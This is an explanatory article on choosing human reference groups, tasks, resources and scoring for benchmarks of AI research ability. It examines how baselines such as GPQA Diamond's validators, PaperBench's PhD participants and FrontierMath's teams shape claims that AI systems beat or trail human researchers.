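# Choosing Human Reference Groups and Tasks for Benchmarks of AI Research Ability

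## What it means to compare an AI system with human researchers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Benchmarks of AI research ability use tasks taken from research, most often machine-learning research, and their designers usually have some people attempt the same tasks so that readers can compare a model's score with a human one. Claims that an AI system works "at the level of a PhD student" or "better than experts" rest on such comparisons. In October 2026, one comparison favored AI and another favored humans. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported that the best model tested outdid expert researchers at planning machine-learning experiments. In InnovationEval, models fell far short of a result that one research team had published. Both findings can be right because the two tests compared models with different people on different tasks.

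### The four parts of a comparison

A comparison between an AI system and human researchers has four parts: the task, the resources allowed, the scoring, and the reference group, which is the kind of people the human score represents. Changing any one of these can reverse the result, even if the AI system stays the same.

The choice of reference group can change the result of a comparison. Suppose a benchmark has a single task, which is to shorten the training time of a small language model as much as possible, in eight hours on one machine, without making the model worse. An AI system cuts the time by 30%. The designers also recruit engineers who speed up training code for a living. The typical engineer cuts the time by 45%, so the designers report that the system is below human level. Another team uses the same task, time limit, machine and scoring, but recruits PhD students who study machine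 learning and have rarely needed to make code fast. The typical student cuts the time by 20%, so this team reports that the same system is above human level. Both reports are accurate, but both mislead a reader who takes "human" to mean people in general. The recruits are called baseliners, and their measured performance is the human baseline, which was 45% in the first report and 20% in the second.

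Changing the task can also change whether models or humans score higher. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a trade-press summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, models reached 93% in 2025 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which expert validators had scored 81.2%. On PaperArena, which tests reasoning over scientific papers, the best system reached 38.8% and PhD-level experts 83.5%. Both comparisons used human experts, but not the same ones, and the models may have differed too, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, differences in which experts were recruited are unlikely to explain all of a change that large.

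Resources are everything a participant may use, such as time, money, internet access and computing power. For an AI system, they also include the software around the model. Most current tests of research ability run the model as an agent, working through many steps with tools such as a shell (a command line for operating a computer), code and graphics processors. A run is one complete attempt at a task, by an agent or a person. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by the research organisation Epoch AI in which changing the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score on a software repair benchmark by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

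Computing power needs its own unit because machine-learning research consists largely of training models to see what happens. A common one is the H100 GPU-hour, which is one hour of computing on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Forty GPU-hours can mean forty hours on one chip or one hour on forty chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that these are not interchangeable, because a longer run leaves time to learn from one experiment before designing the next, whereas extra chips only allow more experiments at once.

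Whether AI systems or human researchers come out ahead can depend on how much weight the scoring gives to each quality. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a project in which 936 agents published 936 studies over 12 weeks, in areas such as the later stages of training language models. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigour and clarity, and the human papers scored higher on novelty and significance. Some 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. The agents' lead on rigour is also somewhat uncertain, because running the code exposed flaws that automated reviews of the text had missed.

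Published figures do not always make all four parts clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's internal use of coding agents, gives an estimated success rate of 46% in October 2026 on research tasks "estimated to require two to four hours of human work". It matters a lot whose work that is, because a task that takes an experienced engineer three hours could take a newcomer days.

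A comparison can specify all four parts and still be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill and would recur on new tasks. If the engineers in the invented example won only because they happened to know about a flaw in that training script, a different script could reverse the order, and a benchmark with one task could not reveal this. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that the designers say it measures. A benchmark presented as a test of research ability could rank people and models the same way every time but mainly measure how fast they code.

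A task is contaminated when its solution is in a model's training data or the model can find it online. This makes the benchmark less valid, because the model can recall or look up what the human baseliners have to work out. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. It may still show that models have passed the human baseline, but not by how much.

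### Implementation and research judgement

Research draws on at least two abilities that a single score tends not to distinguish. Implementation means writing code, debugging it and running experiments. Research judgement, which many papers, including Jaffe and Sherburn's, call "research taste", means choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions. Papers differ, however, in what they mean by "designing experiments". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes writing and debugging code, while Jaffe and Sherburn use the phrase for deciding which experiments are worth running. Two papers could therefore agree that AI systems design experiments well but be referring to different abilities.

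For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They disagreed widely about the pace of automation, but all eight expected it to concentrate over the following five years on tasks such as coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. According to Owen, high-level planning takes relatively little of a researcher's time but is crucial to a project's productivity. An agent that saved most of a researcher's hours might therefore still leave this planning undone. Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks likewise mainly test software engineering and neglect other stages, such as generating research ideas and deciding which to pursue.

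OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest that implementation is not always easier for agents than judgement. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, a press account of the same report, gives 58% for analytical assignments and 43% for building research infrastructure, roughly the reverse of what Owen's interviewees would have predicted. These figures support only tentative conclusions, because the success rates are OpenAI's own estimates and "analytical assignments" could include routine summaries of data as well as the interpretation of a surprising result. TechRadar also reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning.

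A test that runs from a research question to a finished result measures both an agent's ideas and its coding, so a low score could come from a poor idea or a bug. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by giving all the coding to a separate, fixed agent. Otherwise, someone has to read the logs to find the cause. A team centred on Princeton University spent over a hundred hours reading logs for the two case studies reported in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team concluded that the agents lacked judgement, because the agents proposed directions that expert reviewers found impressive but quickly dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data.

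### Why research is harder to test than question answering

A benchmark like GPQA has an answer key, so scoring is quick and the designers can check beforehand that the answers are correct. One person can attempt many questions in a day.

Research has no answer key, and even something close to one takes a lot of work to build. PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, asks agents to reproduce 20 published machine-learning papers from their text, without the original code. Scale AI's *OpenAI’s PaperBench* explains that, although the results were already known, the designers had to work with the papers' authors to develop rubrics that split the work into more than 8,000 gradable outcomes. Nobody can write such a rubric in advance for original research, because nobody knows what the result will be. Success is often unclear for a long time, and a good researcher may spend much of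 a project testing hypotheses and backtracking. A grader who sees only the final product could mistake this for wasted effort.

The results arrive late and are noisy. Training a model can take days, and a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on a full-scale attempt to learn whether an idea meant for very large models works. Training also involves chance. Two copies of the same model trained from different random starting values will usually score a little differently, so a small improvement may be luck. Repeating the experiment helps researchers check this, but it uses compute that could have gone to testing another idea. A participant who skips the repeats may look more productive for a while, and will have an advantage on a benchmark that scores only the best result.

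Long tasks can make a benchmark less reliable. If a single attempt takes a skilled person several days, the benchmark's designers can afford only a few tasks and a few baseliners. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists realism and cost as two notable obstacles. The most consequential AI research happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot observe it well, and imitating it at its true scale takes more GPUs than most benchmark budgets allow.

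Benchmark designers commonly choose problems with a numerical measure to improve, such as a model's error rate or training time, so that a computer can score each attempt. This tilts the selection towards research in which progress is easiest to check. AI as Normal Technology criticizes existing evaluations for this, arguing that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, and that observers have taken this progress as a sign that AI systems will soon automate AI research as a whole.

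### Safety thresholds, forecasts and the record so far

The accuracy of these comparisons can affect safety and policy decisions. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that several of these list the automation of AI research as a capability to track. Some describe the threshold in terms of a kind of human researcher. Under those frameworks, a baseline drawn from weak researchers would trigger the precautions early, and one drawn from exceptional researchers would trigger them late. Governments face a similar problem in deciding whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, a choice Chan and colleagues mention.

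Forecasts of AI progress can also depend on which experts and tasks are chosen, because AI systems that do research well could speed up the development of their successors. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superhuman AI moved forward by about a year and a half. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, but the shift gives some idea of how much the choice of two dozen experts and eight tasks can affect a predicted date.

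Most of the evidence is very recent. RE-Bench in 2024 and PaperBench in 2025 recorded how the scores of agents and people rose with more time or money, and both found that agents scored higher than people at small budgets but lower at large ones. In 2026 several groups studied research judgement. The Princeton-centred team asked researchers with two unpublished papers to review agents' attempts at the same research questions, and they rejected both. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project separate from TasteVal, tested how well models judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 60% on agreement with experienced researchers, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. TasteVal and InnovationEval followed in October. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its general index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from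 its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

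## Novices, PhD students, entry-level staff and experts as reference groups

Benchmark designers can compare an AI system with, in rough order of skill, representative adults, skilled people from other fields, PhD students, entry-level research staff, experienced specialists or top performers. The right choice depends on what they want to find out. Someone worried about misuse wants to know whether people with no training in a field could now use an AI system to produce expert-level work, so the useful comparison is with outsiders. An employer wants to know whether the system could do a junior hire's job. A forecaster wants to know whether it would speed up the people who already make most of the progress, and outperforming students is little evidence of that.

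### Human groups on a single scale

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place several of these groups on one scale. It extended the "Rosetta Stone", a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed to compare AI models with no benchmarks in common. The method gives every model a capability value and every benchmark a difficulty value, on the assumption that a single underlying ability explains all the scores. The lab collected human scores from published work, sorted them into tiers and calculated a capability value for each tier as if it were another model.

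| Tier | Value | When AI models passed it, by the lab's estimate | Human scores behind the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 | Crowd workers on two sets of exam-style questions; a human score on a trivia test |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 | PhD-level people outside their own field on GPQA Diamond; graduates on school maths; one computer science PhD student on competition maths; college students on computer-use tasks |
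| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 | Two groups on GPQA Diamond; an estimate for a general-knowledge exam |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet (GPT-5 stood at 2.81) | Eight teams on research-level maths; agreement between experts on finance questions |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Not yet | The top player on a geolocation test; one olympiad medallist on competition maths |

Most tiers are based on only two to four scores, so the values are less precise than they look. The top tier consists of two people who took unrelated tests. In the domain-expert tier, one score is a guess by the benchmark's creators, and the other two come from the same benchmark. The lab also treats the medallist's 90% and the PhD student's 40% as scores on the hardest level of the maths test, although its table marks both as scores on all levels. Both would probably have scored lower on the hardest problems alone.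 None of the scores comes from a machine-learning research task.

The order of the tiers also depends on which tests the lab includes. It left out 8 of 38 benchmarks, many of them tests of common sense, because people find them easy and AI models have found them hard. When the lab put them back, average humans came out above both skilled generalists and domain experts, because the method treats a benchmark as difficult if AI models do badly on it. Crowd workers therefore got a high value for answering everyday questions. The skilled generalists had taken almost only hard science tests, and the experts had taken none of the everyday ones. When the lab filled some of the gaps with extrapolated scores, most expert groups moved back above the average human, who still ranked higher than the lab thought plausible.

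The lab projects that models will reach the top tier by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That tier is defined by two people, which makes it a weak target for a forecast. The lab also warns that a model that matches domain experts on these closed questions cannot necessarily replace them at work.

### Representative adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes the broadest reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. These people and the AI system would get the same tasks, instructions and tools. The system's result would be the percentage of people it outperforms, calculated separately for ten cognitive abilities, such as attention, memory and reasoning. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the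 sample on each ability.

This baseline shows whether a system can do what most adults can do. That suits claims about general intelligence, which interest Burnell and colleagues, but it works badly for research. A sample of a thousand adults would probably contain one or two machine-learning researchers at most. Nearly everyone else would score close to zero on a task such as replicating a machine-learning paper, so a poor but working replication and an excellent one would both place a system near the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability, and they regard tests of real workflows as a necessary complement.

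An ordinary adult's hour costs less than a specialist's, but designers need many people for a representative sample and have to match it to the population. Most existing "average human" scores come from workers on online crowdsourcing platforms, without this matching. Some designers also screen the workers. For ScienceQA, one of the exam-style sets in the lab's bottom tier, participants needed at least a high-school education and had to pass some qualifying examples. This screening removes careless participants but makes the remaining group less average.

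### Skilled people from other fields

The best-known baseline of skilled outsiders comes from GPQA. Its designers wanted questions that a clever person could not answer with a search engine, so they gave each question to three people who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields. One of the benchmark's makers writes in a post on NYU's website that these outsiders spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. They got only 34% right even with unrestricted web access, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Random guessing would give 25%.

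A model that scores far above capable outsiders who can search the web has knowledge or reasoning ability that they cannot quickly replace by searching. This matters for misuse because the model might give outsiders something the web does not. But the score is only indirect evidence of what they could achieve with the model's help. Someone who gets the right answer to a chemistry question from a chatbot may still be unable to carry out the reaction. A direct test would compare a group of outsiders who have the model with a group who don't.

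GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting the salary of the post's author, and its experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. The author's rough breakdown is two hours of paid time per question: 30 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for each of two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of three outsiders. By that estimate, half of the paid time went to the outsiders' baseline.

People with PhDs in other fields are also unusual novices, because they know how to read a technical paper and when to distrust a source. Members of the public would probably do worse on the same questions, so this group's results may be a poor guide to how the public would perform.

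### Two groups of experts on GPQA Diamond

Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert baselines for it. The original validators, who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant fields, scored 81.2%. Another group, which the lab describes as PhD-level experts OpenAI recruited, scored 69.7%. PhD-level people from other fields scored 21.9%.

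The validators' 81.2% on Diamond is inflated because the designers used the validators' own answers to choose the questions. According to the NYU post, a question entered the set if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. At least one validator was therefore right on every question, so their accuracy could not fall below 50%, however weak they were. If p is the share of questions that both answered correctly, their accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2. A score of 81.2% means that both were right on about 62% of the questions and only one was right on the rest.

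*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describe a stricter rule, which required both experts to be right. Under that rule, the validators would have scored 100% by construction, so the looser rule fits the reported figure better.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much filtering can raise expert accuracy. Expert validators scored 65% on the unfiltered collection. Suppose that two validators answered each question, each with an independent 65% chance of getting it right. If the designers had kept every question that at least one of them got right, accuracy on the remaining questions would be 0.65/(1 − 0.35²), or about 74%. The actual rule was stricter, so it would raise the figure further even though the experts knew no more. Part of the increase is legitimate, though, because some of the removed questions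 were ambiguous or wrong, and experts should not lose marks for failing those. A fair measure of what these experts know therefore probably lies between 65% and the 81.2% they scored after filtering.

The outsiders' 21.9% has the opposite problem, because Diamond includes only questions that at least two of the three outsiders got wrong. Random guessers would average about 17% on the questions that passed this filter. If each outsider had a 34% chance of answering any question correctly before filtering, the average afterward would be about 20%, close to the recorded score. A score below 25% therefore does not show that the outsiders would have done better by guessing.

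OpenAI's recruits had no part in choosing the questions, so the 69.7% does not have this flaw. However, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, describes the recruits only as experts with PhDs, so readers cannot tell how closely their specialities matched the questions or how hard they tried. Some of the 11.5-point gap between the two groups may come from differences in speciality and effort, and some from the selection of questions, but the published figures do not separate these effects.

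In 2024, OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. That claim depended on which experts were the reference group, because o1's 77.3% was higher than the score of the experts OpenAI recruited but lower than that of the original validators. The label "PhD-level" also hid large differences between subjects, since o1 scored 92.8% in physics and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI added that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

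Later sources have mixed up the baselines. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page attributes the 69.7% to the original GPQA paper. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on Diamond, but that figure comes from the unfiltered questions. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) rounds the expert baseline to 70%. The best score that Artificial Analysis lists is now 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, so models have passed all of these groups. The choice of group still changes the reported lead, which is about 15 points over the original validators and 31 over the 65% figure. Further gains may also mean less than they seem to, because some Diamond questions probably contain mistakes. According to the NYU post, a model near the top of the scale may improve partly by getting better at predicting the question writers' errors.

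### PhD students in the field

PhD students are a popular reference group for research benchmarks because they have some research training and are easier to hire than senior staff. Comparing a system with them shows whether it can do the kind of work a supervisor would give someone still in training. PhD students also differ a lot from one another. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab wanted to separate second-year students from senior researchers, but found too few consistently labelled scores to do so.

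*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of replicating published machine-learning papers, has a much-cited human baseline of eight people who were studying for or had finished a PhD in machine learning at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Cornell. The organisers screened candidates by CV and then with a technical test. Participants were assigned to the papers they felt most confident about, with three independent attempts at each of four papers. After a week, the organisers extended only the best attempt at each paper. Participants worked part-time over up to four weeks, with one GPU and any AI assistants they liked.

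The human score was 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. It covers only three of the benchmark's 20 papers, because the attempt at the fourth ended at 24 hours. It is also the best of three attempts, while the o1 results are averages over repeated runs. Even if everyone were equally skilled, and attempts at a paper varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would on average beat a typical attempt by about 8 points. The 41.4% is better read as what a small team of well-matched, screened PhD researchers could score by relying on its most promising member. An ordinary PhD student with an assigned paper would probably have scored lower.

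The paper and press coverage describe the group differently. Starace and colleagues call the participants "top ML PhDs" in their summary and use their best attempts as an "expert" score. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that eight computer science PhD students reached 41.4% after 48 hours, but doesn't mention that the score covers only three papers and uses the best of three attempts. A reader could easily conclude that 41.4% was the eight students' average over the whole benchmark.

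The AI side of the comparison is also out of date. The best model in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% across all 20 papers, and developers have since replaced every model tested there. The finding that PhD researchers were ahead therefore describes early 2025. Newer models can still be compared with the human baseline if they attempt the same three papers, but the people in that baseline could use the AI assistants of the time, which makes them a different reference group from people with today's assistants or with none.

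At GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, a single 48-hour attempt for a baseline like this would cost about $4,800 in wages. Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an automatic judge.

Researchers can save money by using work that a student has already done. Fish (2026) did this in *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, with the author as the only member of the reference group. The problem, from economic theory, is which public goods a planner should offer so that every good offered has enough users and no good left out has too many people who would prefer it. Two senior researchers had stopped work on it in 2020, leaving an unpublished five-page manuscript. Fish joined them as a first-year PhD student, and the three proved stronger results. In 2026 Fish gave the old manuscript to GPT-5.5 Pro to see how far the model would get from the same starting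 point.

The model matched the published result on one of the theorem's two sides in all three attempts. It made no valid progress on the other side in six attempts, one of which ended in a flawed proof. Fish concludes that the model was slightly less effective than the student, but calls the student's advantage fragile. When the model started from the published paper instead, it improved on the second side in all ten attempts.

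This design holds the problem and the starting point fixed, which few comparisons do, but the resources were very unequal. The student had two senior collaborators, while the model worked alone for roughly 30 to 90 minutes per attempt. One student also cannot represent first-year students in general, and this one had joined a project that ended in a publication. The test is better evidence of what the model could have added to that collaboration than of how it compares with PhD students.

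### Experienced specialists and top performers

Testing whether AI systems could advance the research frontier faster requires comparing them with experienced specialists, who do much of the work that advances it now. These specialists are also the hardest people to recruit. According to the NYU post, those with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already and are not looking for extra income. An "expert" baseline is therefore likely to consist of experts with spare time, who may not be the ones leading their field.

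METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, needed a human baseline for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors about their past work instead of hiring people to attempt the task. Their answers implied that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. They were the right people to ask because they had improved the record themselves. But METR calls the estimate highly uncertain, and people recalling their successes may undercount the hours they spent on ideas that failed.

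Another approach is to ask specialists how much more they get done with AI. METR cites self-reported gains of around four times for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and around two times in its own research, and notes that both reports include strong cautions. A productivity gain also measures something different from a baseline, because a system could double a specialist's output by taking over the coding and still be unable to do the specialist's job.

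Some designers combine several experts into one score, which makes it even harder to match. The maths score for the "committee of domain experts" on the Rosetta Stone scale comes from a competition that Epoch AI held on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About forty people in eight teams had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, and o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on the benchmark, solved 22%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the teams' combined score of 35%, which counts every problem that at least one team solved. No single team came near that score.

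The term "committee of experts" overstates the teams' expertise and how much they collaborated. Most teams were a roughly even mix of undergraduates and subject specialists, no team had specialists in all four advanced areas, and the eight teams never worked together. Epoch AI considers 35% a little too high as a human baseline because it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model one. It considers 19% somewhat too low, given the missing expertise, and puts human performance on the competition problems at about 20 to 30%. The model scored above, within or below the human baseline depending on which of these figures is used.

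Mixed groups like this can be cheap. Participants who won no prize received $150, or about $33 an hour, a third of GPQA's hourly rate. The contest itself presumably provided some of the motivation.

A top performer is the right reference for a claim that a system is superhuman, meaning that it does better than any person. Records often exist already, in competition results or on leaderboards, so the baseline may cost nothing. But a record depends partly on luck and on how many people tried. The best result among ten thousand entrants will usually beat the best among ten, even if typical entrants are equally good. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile of their sample to its maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. In research, the top performer may also be a different person for each task, since someone who holds the record for making training code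 fast may be ordinary at choosing research questions.

### Job titles as yardsticks

Entry-level research staff fall between PhD students and experienced specialists. They are the natural reference group for judging whether a company could replace a junior hire with AI, but companies tend to refer to them by job title without measuring how well they do on any fixed set of tasks.

Safety frameworks have used job roles to define capability thresholds. Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one of its AI research thresholds at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers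 worked in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 wording, used a whole team as the reference, with a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of any group of Google researchers who improve AI algorithms, at a similar cost. Starace and colleagues suggest PaperBench as a measure for all three companies' frameworks, but its human baseline consists of PhD researchers replicating papers, which matches none of the three roles.

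OpenAI used a still more junior title in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its report *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. Although "intern" suggests a beginner, the definition measures tasks by a skilled researcher's time, and an actual intern might need weeks for the same task or fail to finish it. The definition also sets no required success rate, which matters because OpenAI estimates that agents still fail at more than half of much shorter tasks.

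Anthropic asked its staff whether Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. According to METR, the model's system card reports that four of the 18 respondents thought it could if engineers spent three months improving its scaffold.

This is 22% of the respondents, and if they were a random sample of the staff, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 45%. A larger survey would narrow that range but would still measure opinion. Respondents may have had different junior colleagues in mind, or different ideas of what replacing them involves. They also had to predict how much three months of engineering would help. The answers are a useful warning, since the respondents presumably know the work well and several took the possibility seriously, but the answers do not measure how the model performs on an entry-level researcher's tasks.

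A job title such as "entry-level researcher" roughly specifies one of the four parts of a comparison, the reference group, but hardly specifies the task, the resources or the scoring. The group a title describes can also change. A junior researcher in 2026 works with AI tools that did not exist two years earlier, so the same title describes a more productive person each year. OpenAI's threshold avoids this by using 2024 as the point of comparison, although over time fewer people will be able to say from experience how they worked then.

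Replacement is also a stricter test than a high average score. A system might complete 90% of a junior researcher's assignments, but the company might still need a person for the rest, particularly if nobody can tell in advance which assignments will fail. However, junior hiring could fall long before any system crosses an "entry-level researcher" threshold, because a company could give the remaining work to senior staff.

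A job title is more useful as a reference group when it is tied to specific tasks. A company could collect the assignments it gave its most recent junior hires, record how long each one took and how often a supervisor accepted the result, and then give the same assignments to an AI agent under the same supervision. This would provide a measured human baseline for entry-level staff, but only for those hired by one company in one year.

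## Giving human participants a fair attempt

A human baseline should represent the ability of the chosen reference group, so the people recruited need conditions that let them show that ability. If a skilled engineer spends two hours of an eight-hour test getting unfamiliar software to run, their score will be too low and the AI system will look better than it is. Other mistakes, such as leaving out everyone who gave up, have the opposite effect.

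Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, examined how well existing baselines deal with such problems. They drew on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, and on how psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people, to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that most of the comparisons are not very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people or gave people and AI systems tasks that differed in substance.

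Readers can often allow for a weakness in a human baseline if the report discloses it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI system's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why. Some published claims fall far short of this level of detail. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) cites a claim that software had surpassed people at classifying images, which rested on one human annotator in a study that gave no details of that person's test.

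### Recruiting and screening

Designers should write down what qualifies someone for the group before they start recruiting, including the field, the kind of experience and how recent it must be. If the definition is vague, anyone who answers the advertisement can join, and these people may have less relevant experience than the group's label suggests, which favours the AI system. If designers tighten the definition after seeing the scores, for instance by deciding that the three lowest scorers were not experts, the human baseline goes up and the AI system looks worse.

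The recruiting channel narrows the group further. *Think Fast* (2026), which relates AI models' abilities to the time people need for the same tasks, recruited participants through professional networks. This is a quick way to find capable people, but they are likely to resemble the designers and one another. Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team, who bring their own assumptions about how to do the task. Team members may also know how the scoring works, which would inflate the human baseline. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, avoided this by having one group of experts build the questions and another answer them.

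Screening can also skew the comparison. A short technical test removes people who cannot use the tools. But if designers test PhD students on problems much like the benchmark's and keep only the top quarter, the AI system will look weaker relative to ordinary PhD students than it is.

### Preparation and pay

An agent usually starts a test in a scaffold that its developers have debugged over many trial runs. People need an equivalent, such as a practice task in the same environment. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot to check that participants understand the instructions, that the pay is fair and that technical faults don't get in the way. Without these steps, part of the human score measures how quickly people get used to the set-up, which favours the agent.

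Familiarity with the code can matter even more. A maintainer might take an hour to fix a bug that would take a newly hired contractor a day. An agent that needs three hours is faster than the contractor but slower than the maintainer. Research staff mostly work on code they know, so if the claim is about replacing staff, comparing the agent with newcomers makes it look better than it should.

Participants can also be prepared too much. If they see the task in advance, they can plan their attempt before the timed work begins. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but gave them only an outline of the problem they would face. SciPredict measured the effect of missing knowledge by asking people the questions once without the necessary background information and once with it. The two rounds are not quite comparable for people, because by the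 second they have had more time to think about the questions and may remember them, whereas a model normally starts afresh.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had the strictest rule on preparation, barring participants from studying the subject between sessions. The trial gave all participants, who were novices, access to the internet, and gave some of them AI models as well. The rule keeps the two groups comparable, but a determined beginner would study at home, so both groups' results may understate what such a person could achieve.

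Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, paid $340 for a nominal four and a half hours, or about $76 an hour. METR (2026) cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour between two studies of software developers, and believes the cut made participants more selective about taking part and about which tasks they submitted. Poor pay will usually lower the human score and so favour the AI system. A flat fee also gives people little reason to spend a fourth hour improving a result that already works. Some designers therefore pay for performance. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, added ten cents for each correct item.

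### Equal conditions and fair conditions

Identical conditions do not always suit people and agents equally well. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lets a person attempt an existing agent task and submit the answer with a typed command, according to the institute's *Human Agent* page. This removes accidental differences in the files and the scoring, but someone who normally works in a graphical editor will be slower in a bare command line, where many agents do all their work.

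Time is harder to equalise. An agent can read a long paper in moments and write code much faster than anyone can type, and its developers can run many copies at once. People are slower and get tired, but they remember what failed last week and understand a problem much better after a month of work than on the first day. Giving both the same time limit therefore favours the agent if the limit is short and tends to favour people if it is long.

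PaperBench shows that the time limit can change whether people or a model score higher. OpenAI's o1 led the human baseline early on, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. People gained little in the first hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and pulled ahead after 24 hours. With a six-hour limit, the same comparison would have shown o1 ahead.

The same number of recorded hours can reflect different amounts of work. Starace and colleagues counted overnight experiment runs as working time, which makes participants look slower. But participants could also think about the problem between their part-time sessions, and this uncounted time would make them look faster. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel out.

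Cowley and colleagues use the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what a participant does in a given test, and competence, what the participant is able to do. A designer who wants to know whether an agent could meet a company's deadlines should impose those deadlines on everyone and compare performance. But a claim about research ability concerns competence, so humans and agents each need enough time and suitable tools to show what they can do. Since no single time limit suits both, it is safer to report scores at several limits, as Starace and colleagues did.

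### How the FrontierMath competition shaped its baseline

Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition, in which o4-mini-medium narrowly beat the average team, shows how a format can both raise and lower a human baseline. Teams of four or five people could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. A team of four that divided up the 23 problems would have had about 47 minutes of one person's time for each within the limit of four and a half hours. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent around 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone, so there was little time for false starts or for a teammate to check an answer. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and time spent on one did not reduce the time available for the others. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time.

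Recruitment also held the teams back, because most participants came from the mathematics community around Boston, which has few specialists in analysis. But the choice of problems helped them. Epoch AI wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, so it picked problems that needed less background or suited the specialists who had signed up. The same teams would have met many more problems outside their fields on the full benchmark.

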